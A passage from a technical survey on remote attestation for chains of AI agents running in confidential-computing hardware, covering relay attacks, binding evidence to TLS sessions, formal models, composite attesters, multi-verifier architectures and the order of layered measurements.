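Line 4 of the argument requires the agent that passed the check to be the one that did the work. Suppose again that B's company has moved B to an ordinary server, but has kept one TDX machine running with the approved software. A connects to the ordinary server and sends it a nonce. The server forwards the nonce to the TDX machine, gets back a genuine report that contains it, and passes the report to A. The signature, firmware version, measurement and nonce are all correct, so A sends the user's question to the ordinary server.

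This is a *relay attack*. Bryan Parno described a version of it in 2008 and named it the cuckoo attack. The attacker only needs to find a machine that would pass the check and forward the questions to it, without forging anything or breaking any hardware. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes a further step that makes the attack hard to notice. The attacker reads the request and then passes it to the legitimate service, so the client gets the correct answer. In the example, the ordinary server could copy each invoice and let the TDX machine do the analysis.

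The same thing can happen on the other side of a connection. C has reasons to check B before opening the invoice database, and *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a protocol for such cases, in which a program inside a TEE requests evidence about the client application calling it. The TEE program can't contact the machine's attestation service directly, so requests and evidence pass through the client application. A malicious client could forward the request to a different machine running the expected software. *PRA-TLS* lists resistance to relaying as a separate requirement from resistance to replayed and altered evidence. A nonce shows that the evidence was produced recently, but not which machine produced it.

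Birkholz and colleagues therefore require that evidence be securely associated with the environment it describes. The usual remedy, as with A's AMD report, is to put a hash of the connection's public key in the report's user-supplied field. B's machine includes the nonce as well:

$$\mathrm{Hash}(\text{nonce},\ \mathit{pk}_B)$$

where $\mathit{pk}_B$ is B's public key. A recomputes the hash using the public key of the connection it is actually on. The ordinary server now has two options, and both fail. If it presents its own key, the hash doesn't match. If it presents $\mathit{pk}_B$, it can't complete the connection, because it lacks the private key.

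This works only as long as the private key stays on the TDX machine. The hardware copies the user-supplied field into the report without interpreting it, so a valid report does not show how the machine generated the key or whether anyone else has a copy. If the approved version of B has a backup feature that exports its keys, B's company can install the exported key on the ordinary server and the relay works again. Whoever writes A's policy for B therefore has to check how B's code handles the key, and a user who relies on that policy depends on this check having been done.

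The key included in B's evidence determines who can use that evidence. If the key belongs to the connection between A and B, only A can check that the evidence matches the connection. The user is not part of that session and can't repeat the check. If the evidence contains the hash of a *signing* key, and B signs its answer with that key, anyone who later receives the evidence and the answer can check that they belong together. A third party two hops away needs this second arrangement to avoid relying on A's report. It does not protect the data that A sends to B, which still requires evidence that matches the connection.

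### Attestation in TLS

The agents in the example would almost certainly connect over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Each TLS connection begins with a *handshake*, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and at least the server proves its identity. *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, Sardar et al., 2026) notes that the handshake establishes trust in the other side's network name but gives no assurance about its software or hardware. This Internet-Draft, a work in progress, is part of the discussions in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group SEAT and collects the properties that a combination of TLS and attestation should have.

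An attester can produce its evidence before, during or after the handshake. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) report that an IETF area director asked for an exhaustive study of attestation during the handshake. For this they used ProVerif, a tool that searches a formal description of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network.

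A larger group published the results and their consequences in September in an individual Internet-Draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). They examine seven ways of tying evidence to a TLS session during the handshake. Four use a single value: a random number from the client's TLS messages, a nonce that the client sends for attestation, a value that TLS can export early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combine these values. Sardar and colleagues report that all seven allow relay attacks.

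Sardar and colleagues argue that evidence must include a value derived from a secret that only the two ends of a connection can compute. An attacker in the middle has one session with the client and another with the genuine machine. It can copy a nonce or a public key between them, but it can't make both sessions have the same shared secret, so evidence that depends on one session's secret is useless in the other. Including such a value is difficult during a handshake because the keys that protect application data depend on handshake messages that the server sends after its evidence. They conclude that attestation inside the handshake may be unable to bind evidence to those keys.

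*TEE Anchor* (2026) gives a milder verdict. It calls schemes that bind only a nonce weak, and schemes that bind session data such as the server's certificate robust. By that standard, several of the seven mechanisms should be safe. The difference seems to come at least partly from assumptions about the attacker. Sardar and colleagues allow for a leak of the private key that the software inside the confidential machine uses for TLS. An attacker with that key can impersonate the server in a new session. Evidence tied to a particular session's shared secret would reveal the impersonation, but evidence that contains only the matching public key would not. Such a leak doesn't seem far-fetched for an agent that runs for weeks with a long-lived key.

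*TEE Anchor* adds proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation and is housed where physical attacks are not feasible. This would stop an outsider from redirecting A's connection to a machine at an unsecured site. It would help less in the example above, where B's own company runs the relay, because the proof assumes the organisation is honest.

Vendors have taken the findings seriously. Sardar and colleagues first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. In March 2026, Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing, published an advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, which was rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Edgeless Systems and Privasys published advisories in the summer. Privasys then archived two implementations of early attestation and moved to attestation after the handshake. The September draft lists 14 published entries, at least three of which describe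 the same flaw under different numbers. It also lists Meta's AI specification and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as still vulnerable, but this is the finders' own analysis.

An IETF draft for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn in July 2026. A related draft keeps the idea, with a new binding value and a stage after the handshake for repeated checks. Sardar and colleagues object that the new value still contains no shared secret, and question the purpose of attestation during the handshake if a later stage is needed anyway. They are arguing for one side, as their draft's title makes clear, but the underlying analysis has passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a European security conference.

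Sardar (2026) outlines the alternative in slides for the IETF's cryptography research group. The client and server first complete an ordinary handshake. The client then sends an authentication request over the encrypted connection, and the server replies with an authenticator containing a certificate, a signature, the evidence and a final integrity check. The client validates the authenticator and appraises the evidence before it sends anything sensitive. Since the connection's keys already exist, the evidence can depend on them. Sardar and colleagues write that this may prevent relay attacks, and *TEE Anchor* expects that it will. Both statements are weaker than the formal results against the seven earlier mechanisms.

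*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents TLSLatch, a system that requires no changes to a service's application, certificates or TLS library. In each TLS 1.3 handshake, the server contributes a temporary public value, its *key share*, from which both sides compute the shared secret. TLSLatch attests that this value originated inside the protected virtual machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. An impostor that used its own key share would fail the check.

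The ProVerif study by Sardar and colleagues is limited to handshakes in which only the server authenticates itself. This matters for chains because A and B may each want evidence from the other before they exchange anything, and so may B and C.

### What the formal models prove

The ProVerif study covers a single connection. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the transitivity argument by proving that a program can safely rely on a second program's check of a third.

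The setting is a *capability machine*, a processor on which a program can reach memory only through unforgeable tokens called capabilities. A program can request to become an *enclave*, with memory that nothing else can access. The processor records the enclave's identity, which is a hash of its code and its location in memory, and gives the enclave a private means of sealing messages. Any other program can query the processor for the identity behind a seal.

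To reason about such a machine, one first states a property for each enclave of interest, such as that every value it seals equals 42. One then proves from the enclave's code that the property always holds and that the enclave never leaks its sealing key. A general theorem covers all other code on the machine, including code an attacker wrote. It guarantees that any value with an enclave's seal has that enclave's property, no matter what code passed it along.

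One of the three case studies is a chain with two links. A *reader* enclave reads the value 21 from a memory location that stands in for a sensor. A *transformer* enclave checks the reader's identity, obtains the value and doubles it. The main program checks only the transformer, so, like the user, it relies on a check that it didn't make. Rousseau and colleagues prove that whenever the main program gets past its own check, the result it receives is 42, even though untrusted code creates both enclaves and passes the messages between them.

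The proof works because it supplies the premises that attestation alone does not. The transformer's check is part of its code, and therefore of its identity. Whoever writes the proof has to examine what the transformer accepts. The processor itself records which seal belongs to which enclave, so there is no other machine to relay to.

Another case study deals with two enclaves that check each other. If A's code contains B's expected hash and B's code contains A's, neither hash can be computed first. Rousseau and colleagues verify a model of a solution that Chen and Zhang proposed in 2022. Each program's code gets a *pre-identity*, a hash that leaves out the list of partners. All the pre-identities then go into a table, and every program holds a copy. With $\|$ for joining two hashes, B's full identity is

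$$\mathrm{id}(B) = \mathrm{pre}(B)\ \|\ \mathrm{hash}(\text{table})$$

A can compute this at run time from its own copy of the table. The same method would let A and B build acceptable measurements of each other into their code, but any update would still change the shared table and therefore every agent's identity.

Rousseau and colleagues checked the whole development, about 35,000 lines, with the proof assistant Rocq. It does not cover a chain across owners, because everything runs on one processor, though the untrusted code can come from anybody. They state that Cerisier does not support remote attestation, which would require a model of cryptography in place of the processor's built-in seals. Cerisier also treats hashes as perfect and has no real input or output. One can prove that ten lines of code always return 42, but no one can write a comparable property for a language model's answers.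 A proof could at most cover the code around the model, for instance by showing that B never sends data to an agent that has failed attestation. Such a proof would already be very useful for the transitivity argument.

Oliver and Kuure (2026), in *Modelling Trust and Trusted Systems*, aim for precise definitions of terms that RFC 9334 describes informally. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the maps between them. The objects in their model are elements (machines or software), claims, results and decisions, and three maps connect them:

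$$\text{elements} \xrightarrow{\ \text{attest}\ } \text{claims} \xrightarrow{\ \text{verify}\ } \text{results} \xrightarrow{\ \text{decide}\ } \text{decisions}$$

An element is trustworthy in their sense if the first two maps can be applied, which means it can offer evidence for somebody to verify. Whether anyone trusts it depends on the third map. Decisions need not be yes or no. Their example has six levels, from full success to total failure. A machine with a valid identity but no measurement and a machine with an acceptable but unsigned measurement are on different intermediate levels, neither of which is higher than the other.

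The obvious rule for a system made of parts is to give it the lowest level among them. If two parts have levels that cannot be ranked against each other, the system gets the highest level that is no better than either. This rule is severe for the example chain. If A passes fully, B has a valid identity without a measurement, and C has a measurement without a signature, the whole chain is rated a total failure, because that is the only level below both B's and C's in Oliver and Kuure's ordering.

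Oliver and Kuure don't believe that real systems work this way. They describe a medical ventilator whose main board has a TPM and whose gas sensor can report only a serial number, with no cryptographic proof. The sensor would fail on its own, but the ventilator as a whole might reasonably pass, because the main board can protect the sensor and vouch for it. They call such arrangements local trust logics, say that their model does not handle them easily, and leave composition to future work.

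An agent that answers for the agents behind it is in a similar position to the main board, except that A has no control over B's machine. The model also assumes that the context of a decision, including its policies and constraints, stays constant from the collection of claims to the decision. That assumption fails across company boundaries because A's and B's companies have their own policies, and Oliver and Kuure note that the model cannot express negotiation between them. Their work therefore clarifies what happens within one hop and identifies the difficulty at the next.

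### How reliability falls with length

Even if every premise is plausible at every hop, small doubts add up. Suppose each link is sound with probability 0.99, where "sound" means that the evidence is genuine and all the premises hold. If the links fail independently, a chain of $n$ links is sound with probability $0.99^n$:

| Links | All links sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.970 |
| 5 | 0.951 |
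| 10 | 0.904 |

Each link in the table is sound with a probability of 0.99. For a ten-link chain to be that reliable, each of its links would have to be sound with a probability of about 0.999, which means failing only a tenth as often. The 0.99 is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real figure. A rule that grades a chain by its lowest-graded link would not capture this effect, because ten links with the same grade would get the same grade as one.

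The calculation assumes that links fail independently, which is doubtful. Links can share a processor design, firmware version or cryptographic library, so one flaw can break several at once. In the example chain, A runs on AMD hardware, but B and C both depend on Intel's SGX, because an SGX enclave signs B's TDX reports and SGX isolates C. Someone who could extract keys from SGX enclaves might forge evidence for both.

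Suppose that each link still has a 0.99 chance of being sound, but half of the risk comes from a flaw that all links share. With probability 0.005 every link fails at once, and otherwise the links fail independently. A chain of ten is then sound with probability 0.946, higher than the 0.904 for fully independent links, because failures that would have been spread over many chains now occur together. No pattern of dependence could push the figure below 0.90, as ten risks of 0.01 can't add up to more than 0.10. But the shared flaw makes it less reliable to ask two separate analysis agents the same question and compare their answers. Both agents are unsound in about one case in 200, compared with one in 10,000 if failures were independent.

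A shared flaw also makes 0.99 a poor description of any particular day. All the links look fine until someone discovers the flaw. An attacker can then use it against every affected link, so the probability for each of them drops at the same time. Attackers also look for the weakest link instead of picking one at random, so an average over many chains is a poor guide to the reliability of a chain that someone has a reason to attack.

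Sardar and colleagues cite a recent manufacturer-level fault in which some AMD Zen 5 processors could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success. Software may use such numbers to generate TLS keys, and a key that someone can guess no longer ties evidence to one machine. Sardar and colleagues add that this does not show that the fault affected AMD's own attestation keys or compromised any particular system. But ten agents on ten affected machines could all have had guessable keys, even if ten different companies ran them and each agent had passed its neighbour's check.

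## How evidence from several agents is combined and appraised

The user can avoid relying on A's judgement of B if a verifier she trusts appraises the evidence from every link. That verifier has to combine reports that differ in format, signer and owner. It has to combine reports even within a single link, because B's machine alone produces two.

### One machine, two reports

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, explains how a GPU like B's signs its report. As the GPU starts, it derives its attestation key from a secret fused into the chip combined with measurements of its firmware. Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier appraises the report much as it would AMD's, using NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report.

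None of this covers the agent's own program, which runs on the CPU. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for clusters of confidential machines, treats the CPU as the trust anchor. The GPU's confidential mode requires a CPU that also supports confidential computing, and the two encrypt the data that passes between them.

Two valid reports may come from different machines. If nothing ties them together, B's company could pair a TDX report from one server with a GPU report from another, and run the model on an unprotected GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes how software in the virtual machine can place the GPU's attestation output in the user-supplied field of the TDX report, so that one signature covers both. The field holds only 64 bytes, so the software has to insert a hash of the output instead of the full output. Omega does much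 the same with its AMD report.

Nesting the reports shows that the virtual machine had the GPU's report when it requested its own, but not that it sends its data to that GPU. To establish where the data goes, the verifier relies on the measured code that sets up the encrypted link.

In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, an Internet-Draft in progress from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for attestation results about machines with several parts. Separately from the verdict on each part, the format has an optional claim for whether all the parts are provably bound to each other, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown".

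### Layers, parts and a lead attester

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two ways of building an attester from smaller pieces. One is a *layered attester*, in which each layer measures the next before starting it. Their example is a device whose read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to change what the read-only memory recorded about it. The result is one set of evidence with claims about every layer.

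A *composite device* has several parts that each produce evidence, and its trustworthiness depends on all of them. One example is a large network router with many slots, only one of which can reach the verifier. That slot is the *lead attester*. It collects the other slots' evidence, adds its own, and describes the router's layout. A *composite attester* is a layered attester, a composite device, or a mixture of the two. B is a mixture because it has layers of software inside its virtual machine and a GPU beside it.

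RFC 9334 left some points unclear, such as whether every part signs its evidence and whether the lead attester appraises that evidence or only passes it on. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possibilities into classes. In August 2026, Richardson and colleagues moved the work to their IETF working group's wiki and reduced the Internet-Draft to a pointer to it, so the March version described below may not be the latest.

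| Class | Arrangement | What the remote verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lead attester reads the other parts directly | One signed report with claims about every part |
| 1 | The lead attester relays the parts' signed evidence | All the evidence |
| 2 | The lead attester appraises the parts itself | Its own evidence and its results about the parts |
| 3B | The lead attester relays the evidence and describes how the parts are attached | All the evidence, which it shares out among other verifiers |
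| 3P | The lead attester obtains results about the parts from outside verifiers | Its own evidence and the outside results |
| 4 | Two attesting environments describe the same target | Evidence from either or both |
| 5 | A mixture of the above | Depends on the mixture |

Class 0 suits old computers, in which the main processor could read an expansion card's memory. On modern connections such as PCIe, the card's firmware controls what the processor reads, and malicious firmware can return whatever values are expected. B's GPU therefore has to sign its own evidence.

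*Proof of Cloud* (2025) is close to Class 4. It combines the TEE manufacturer's evidence with a second root of trust, such as a TPM, from the infrastructure owner to show that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data centre.

The classes also fit the agent chain. A would resemble a Class 1 lead attester if it forwarded B's evidence without examining it, and a Class 2 lead attester if it appraised B and sent the user a verdict. If B obtained a result from an outside verifier and A passed it on, the chain would resemble Class 3P. Richardson and colleagues use the term *stacked* attestation for cases where results become part of somebody else's evidence. The remote verifier then has to assess another verifier's judgement, which layered attestation doesn't require.

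The verifier also has to know how many parts there should be. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a car whose wheels are separate components. A car with only three wheels is not trustworthy, even if all three pass inspection. A fifth wheel may be fine if it is in the holder for the spare.

### Sharing the work among verifiers

Even for B alone, a verifier needs material from Intel, NVIDIA and B's company. In *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think it is unlikely that one verifier will always have what it needs for machines whose parts keep changing, and they describe how several verifiers can divide the work. The IETF working group behind RFC 9334 has adopted the document, and the first working-group version came out in May 2026. It is still a work in progress and covers only the architecture, not message formats.

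In the *hierarchical pattern*, a lead verifier coordinates the others:

1. The lead verifier receives the combined evidence. If there is a signature over the whole, it checks this and stops if the check fails.
2. It splits the evidence into parts.
3. It sends each part to a *component verifier*, which appraises it and returns a signed partial result.
4. It combines the partial results, applies any policy of its own, and sends an aggregated result to the attester or the relying party.

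Intel's commercial verifier, Intel Trust Authority, already works this way for hardware like B's. Intel (2026) describes a client that collects the TDX and GPU evidence separately and sends both to the verifier. Intel appraises the TDX evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service. Intel then checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's reply and embeds the reply in its own signed token. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, even if nothing is wrong with the CPU. Customers can use a local GPU verifier instead, though it still needs reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

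In the *cascaded pattern*, each verifier appraises the part it understands, adds its result, and forwards everything to the next verifier. There is no lead verifier. The last verifier assembles the aggregated result, which travels back along the same route. In the *hybrid pattern*, one verifier in the cascade acts as a lead verifier for others. For example, B's verifier could send the CPU evidence to Intel and the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. The hybrid pattern has the weaknesses of both other patterns.

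### The example chain in both patterns

Suppose A gathers the four reports about the chain and returns them to the user with the answer. The user's firm runs a lead verifier L. Verifiers $V_A$, $V_B$ and $V_C$ can appraise A, B and C respectively.

In the hierarchical pattern, the user sends L everything, L exchanges a request and a reply with each of the component verifiers $V_A$, $V_B$ and $V_C$, and L sends the user one result. That makes eight messages, and the component verifiers can work at the same time. L and each component verifier must fully trust each other and hold each other's keys, but the user needs only L's key.

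If an attacker takes over L, it can approve any agent, combine the results wrongly or leak all four reports. Deshpande and colleagues call L a single point of failure. L still can't alter C's report without $V_C$ detecting the change, because C's hardware signed it, but L can ignore $V_C$'s answer. A compromised $V_B$ does less damage. It can approve a bad B and leak B's evidence, but it never handles the evidence about C.

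In the cascaded pattern, the user sends the four reports to $V_A$, which forwards them to $V_B$, which forwards them to $V_C$. The result comes back the same way. This takes only six messages, but each verifier has to wait for the next. Unless the attesters encrypt each report for its intended verifier, $V_C$ also sees the reports on A and B, which it doesn't need. Neighbouring verifiers must fully trust each other, and the user must fully trust all three.

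A compromised $V_B$ is much more dangerous here because everything to and from $V_C$ passes through it. It can delay the process, leak all the reports, or replace $V_C$'s verdict on the way back. If $V_C$ signed its result, the user could detect the replacement by checking the signature, but Deshpande and colleagues only recommend such signatures. $V_B$ can also drop C's evidence, so the user receives two good results instead of three. She will notice only if she knows the chain had three agents.

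Deshpande and colleagues assume that the keys for signing evidence and results stay safe, even though their attacker can compromise verifiers. This seems optimistic, since an attacker who controls a verifier can often make it sign false results without extracting the key.

B's company could run $V_B$, since it knows which measurements are correct, but the user wants evidence about B partly because she doesn't trust that company. If the company runs $V_B$, it can move B to an ordinary server and approve the result itself. An independent verifier avoids this conflict of interest, but B's company then has to give it the reference values.

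### All the evidence, or a summary from each hop

The user could appraise only A and accept A's summary of B, which includes B's summary of C. This saves her from having every report appraised, but she then has to trust A's and B's checks and policies as well as their code.

Reducing the amount of data is a weak reason to use summaries. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured verification requests for the three CPU technologies in the example chain. With Trustee, an existing open-source verifier, a request was 3,257 bytes for SEV-SNP, 9,030 for TDX and 8,519 for SGX, or about 21 kilobytes in total. The certificates and revocation data that a verifier also needs bring the total to about 89 kilobytes, a figure based partly on estimates. GPU evidence would add to this, but the total would probably still be smaller than many photographs.

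Reusing appraisal results saves work when many users rely on the same chain of agents. If 1,000 users each have all three agents appraised, that takes 3,000 appraisals. If each user appraises only A, while A and B each appraise the next agent in the chain once and reuse the result, it takes 1,002. The saving depends on how old a result each user will accept.

| | All the evidence | A summary from each hop |
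|---|---|---|
| The user must trust | Her verifiers, the hardware makers, and the reference values for A, B and C | Her verifier, A's hardware and code, A's check of B, and B's check of C |
| Appraisals for 1,000 users | 3,000 | 1,002, if A and B reuse their checks |
| CPU evidence per user | About 21 kB, or 89 kB with certificates | About 3 kB, or 9 kB with certificates, plus A's summary |
| The user's side learns | Hardware, firmware and software details for every agent | Details about A, and whatever A includes about the others |

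A supplier might prefer summaries mainly because they limit disclosure. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence can reveal weak firmware and so help attackers target it. In a chain, evidence also reveals business relationships. B's company may not want A's customers to know that it buys data from C's company, because those customers could then go to C's company directly.

Suppliers have separate reasons for hiding reference values and policies. Deshpande and colleagues note that a supplier may not want to reveal its reference values or how they change over time. A list of acceptable builds could show an attacker which old version still passes, and a new entry could reveal an unannounced release. A policy shows what the verifier doesn't check. Even error messages and response times can leak the policy, so Deshpande and colleagues advise verifiers to guard against both kinds of leak. Secrecy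 is still limited, because anyone who sees the evidence from a machine that passed learns at least one acceptable measurement.

One option between the two extremes is for an independent verifier to appraise each link and sign a result, which the agents would forward to the user unopened. She would have to trust the verifiers, but not A's or B's judgement, and would see fewer technical details. Richardson and colleagues also allow a result format that lets the holder disclose some claims and hide others. B could then show that its software is acceptable without revealing the version.

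A user who doesn't want to depend on one verifier could also ask two to appraise the same link. *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024), an expired Internet-Draft, proposed aggregating results in response to inconsistent behaviour by verifiers. A second verifier helps only if its software and reference values do not share the first one's mistakes.

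### Can a proof about a set represent a chain?

Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, try to compress evidence about many components into one short proof. Let $S = \{C_1, \dots, C_n\}$ be a set of components. A function $\mathcal{A}$ produces a proof $\pi = \mathcal{A}(S)$, and a function $V(\pi, S)$ returns 1 if the proof is valid for that set and 0 otherwise. Among the properties they require are

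$$\mathcal{A}(S_1 \cup S_2) = \mathcal{A}(S_1) \oplus \mathcal{A}(S_2) \qquad \text{(composability)}$$

$$\mathcal{A}(\{C_1, \dots, C_n\}) = \mathcal{A}(\{C_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, C_{\sigma(n)}\}) \qquad \text{(order independence)}$$

where $\oplus$ is some way of combining proofs and $\sigma$ is any reordering. A related property, inclusion, lets a new component join without a fresh attestation of all the others.

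Their main construction is a *Merkle tree*, a structure that reduces many hashes to one. The prover hashes every component, sorts the hashes, joins them in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With an odd number of hashes, it pairs the last one with itself. For agents A, B and C, with sorted hashes $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, the root is

$$\pi = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\ \|\ H(h_3 \,\|\, h_3)\big)$$

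Sorting makes the root independent of the order in which the agents arrive. This is convenient for a machine's parts, since it makes no difference whether the verifier receives evidence from the CPU or the GPU first.

The root doesn't record the order in which agents delegated, which the user needs to know. Suppose she permits only B to see raw invoices. In the intended chain, A delegates to B, and B queries C. In another chain, B receives the user's request and delegates to A, which queries C and reads the invoices. Both chains have the same root because they contain the same three agents, so she can't tell from a valid proof which one happened.

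The problem disappears if the components are delegations instead of agents. With $U$ for the user, the intended chain is

$$E = \{(U, A),\ (A, B),\ (B, C)\}$$

and the other is $\{(U, B),\ (B, A),\ (A, C)\}$. The order of the pairs in the set doesn't matter, but the order within each pair does, so the two sets have different roots. Richardson and colleagues suggest something similar for composite attesters, where a list of source and destination pairs can bind the parts together. An order-independent proof can therefore represent a chain, provided that somebody vouches for each pair. The hardware reports don't do this, since they measure software and not who asked whom.

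Pairs alone don't always show which request caused another. If B sends a question back to A, and A then queries C, the set $\{(U, A), (A, B), (B, A), (A, C)\}$ doesn't show whether A queried C for the user or for B. Each pair would also need an identifier for the request that caused it.

Sorted trees are also hard to extend. If a new agent's hash falls in the middle of the sorted list, the pairs change, and the old root and the new hash are no longer enough to compute the new root. Someone has to keep the individual hashes and rebuild part of the tree. This makes composability and inclusion harder to achieve than the equations suggest. Sun and Evans also consider *cryptographic accumulators*, which can add elements to an existing value in any order while keeping the proof the same size. Another option is to merge several signatures into one. They compare the overhead of these constructions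 in theory, and for a chain of three agents the differences in proof size would hardly matter.

Sun and Evans also list *transitivity* as a property, but they mean that a valid proof for a large set implies a valid proof for any smaller set within it. This does not establish whether the user may rely on A's check of B. A Merkle root shows only which hashes somebody combined. If B runs malware, the tree can include the malware's hash like any other, so the verifier still has to appraise the evidence behind each hash.

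### Combining verification code

TrustMee combines the programs that appraise evidence instead of the evidence itself. Ordinarily, a verifier includes separate code for each kind of hardware it supports. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that this code parses data that may come from attackers, and that a bug in the code for one platform can compromise appraisals for every platform.

In TrustMee, the attester sends its evidence with a reference to a *verification component*, a small program that can check the evidence. The verifier fetches the component, hashes it and runs it in a WebAssembly sandbox, which limits its computation and its access to files and the network. The component checks the signature and certificates and extracts the claims. The verifier then compares the claims with its policy and signs a result that includes the component's hash.

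An attester could supply a component that approves everything, so the policy lists which components, or which signers of components, are accepted for a given kind of evidence. The verifier must not let the component's output decide which policy applies, or a malicious component could identify itself as Intel's.

All components have the same interface, so one can call another. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues demonstrated this with a policy for Kata Containers, a system for running packaged programs in virtual machines. The policy determines which programs and commands the machine's host may request. One component checks that the policy's hash matches the value in the hardware report, then reads the policy and lists what it permits. A separate TDX or SEV-SNP component handles the hardware report, so a specialist in container policies could write the policy component without knowing how to parse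 Intel's certificates.

The team timed the hardware components against Trustee's built-in code, with 50 runs per setting and no network delays. The sandboxed SEV-SNP component took 3.67 times as long as the built-in code. When the verifier ran the cryptography outside the sandbox, the component took 1.47 times as long, which added less than 3 milliseconds. The TDX and SGX components were 3.3 and 6.7 percent faster than Trustee's versions, but only because they used a faster library. With the same library in both, the sandbox made them about three times slower. The verifier also has to compile a component before running it for the first time, which took about half a second for SEV-SNP and a quarter of a second for TDX. These delays are small compared with the seconds a language model often takes to answer.

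The three hardware components match the CPUs of A, B and C, so one TrustMee verifier could appraise all three. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues did not build the other two components it would need, one for B's GPU and one to check whether the agents' evidence belongs together. Their demonstration joins layers on a single machine and uses components combined in advance, though choosing them while the verifier runs is a possible extension. A faulty component that the policy accepts can still produce false claims about its own platform.

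TrustMee might also help with the conflict over who runs $V_B$. B's company could write a component containing its secret reference values and send it, encrypted, to an independent verifier inside a TEE. The company would first attest the verifier to make sure nobody could read the component. The user would get a verdict from a machine that B's company doesn't control, and the company would keep its reference values private. A suspicious user would still not be fully satisfied, because she could not see which measurements the secret component accepts. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues leave this use of TrustMee to future work.

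### Why a chain of agents is not a composite device

One organisation usually decides what goes into a composite device. The router's owner chooses the cards for its slots, and the main slot reaches them over links inside the router. In the example chain, three companies choose the software, set the policies and decide what to disclose, and no party has authority over the whole chain. A can collect evidence from B only if B's company cooperates, and A's company can't fix B if the evidence is bad.

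A device's parts are also known before anyone uses it. In the profile by Kostal and colleagues, the CPU and GPUs are in place from deployment and are assumed to stay the same. Adding a GPU later would break the assumptions, so the machine must block it. This allows a simple "all-or-nothing" rule, under which a relying party releases its secrets only after the verifier has established that every part is trustworthy and bound to the rest.

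B decides which tools to call as it works. It may query C, find that some invoices are in euros, and call a currency service that nobody had mentioned. The verifier has no list of expected agents to check the chain against, so a missing or extra agent is hard to notice.

Kostal and colleagues also assume that each GPU keeps the secrets it receives to itself and shares nothing directly with other GPUs. They do not model partial trust or restrictions on how data flows. Agents, however, delegate by passing data on, and the user may trust them to different degrees. For instance, she might let agent A see the final answer but not the invoices, and a single verdict on the whole chain can't represent that.

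The all-or-nothing rule also fails because the agents in the chain are not all known at the start. The user can't wait for every agent to pass appraisal before sending her question, since by the time B decides to call C, she has already sent it to A, and A has forwarded it to B. Each agent can instead check the next before handing over any data, under rules the user set in advance. Without these checks, a verifier can appraise the whole chain only afterwards, when a bad agent may already have copied the data.

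## The order of measurement and the custody of evidence

When agents check one another in turn, an attacker may take control of sound software between one check and the next, so the order of the checks affects what they prove. Most research on this question concerns single machines in which one program inspects another.

### The same checks in two orders

The launch measurement describes B's virtual machine as it was at startup. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, note that Linux inside a TDX or SEV environment is as vulnerable to malicious input and rootkits (malware that hides in the operating system) as Linux anywhere else. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes a similar gap on phones, where current attestation services measure an app when it loads but don't check it while it runs. To detect a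 later attack, some program on the machine has to inspect the others while they run, and an attacker may then target that program.

Suppose B's virtual machine contains an agent program, a scanner that inspects the agent program while it runs, and a small, isolated monitor that can inspect the scanner. An attacker took over the agent program last week and wants both inspections to find nothing wrong. An intact scanner would detect the change, so the attacker also has to control the scanner during the scan.

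If the monitor inspects the scanner before the scanner checks the agent program, a scanner that the attacker took over last week fails the inspection. To avoid detection, the attacker has to take over the scanner after the inspection but before it reaches the agent program, perhaps a few seconds later, or already control the monitor, which is the best protected of the three.

In the reverse order, the corrupted scanner first inspects the agent program and reports that it is clean. The attacker then puts the original scanner back, and the monitor inspects it and finds nothing wrong. The user receives the same two clean results as before. But this time the attacker had a week to break into the scanner and only had to restore it quickly, which is probably easier.

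### Recent or deep

Rowe (2016) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Principles of Layered Attestation*. In his model, a measurement is any inspection of one component by another, such as a hash of a file or a scan of a running program. Every chain of measurements starts at a *root of trust for measurement*. Rowe excludes attacks on the root because no measurement could be trusted if the root were corrupt. The attacker can corrupt or repair any other component at any time.

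Components depend on each other in two ways. One can measure another, or one can help to provide a clean environment in which another runs. The environment matters because a corrupted kernel can defeat an honest virus checker by hiding the infected folder from it. Let $M^{-1}(o)$ be the components that measure $o$, and let $C^{-1}(X)$ be the components that provide the environment for those in a set $X$. A measurement of $o$ is reliable only if everything in this set is sound:

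$$D^1(o) = M^{-1}(o)\ \cup\ C^{-1}\big(M^{-1}(o)\big)$$

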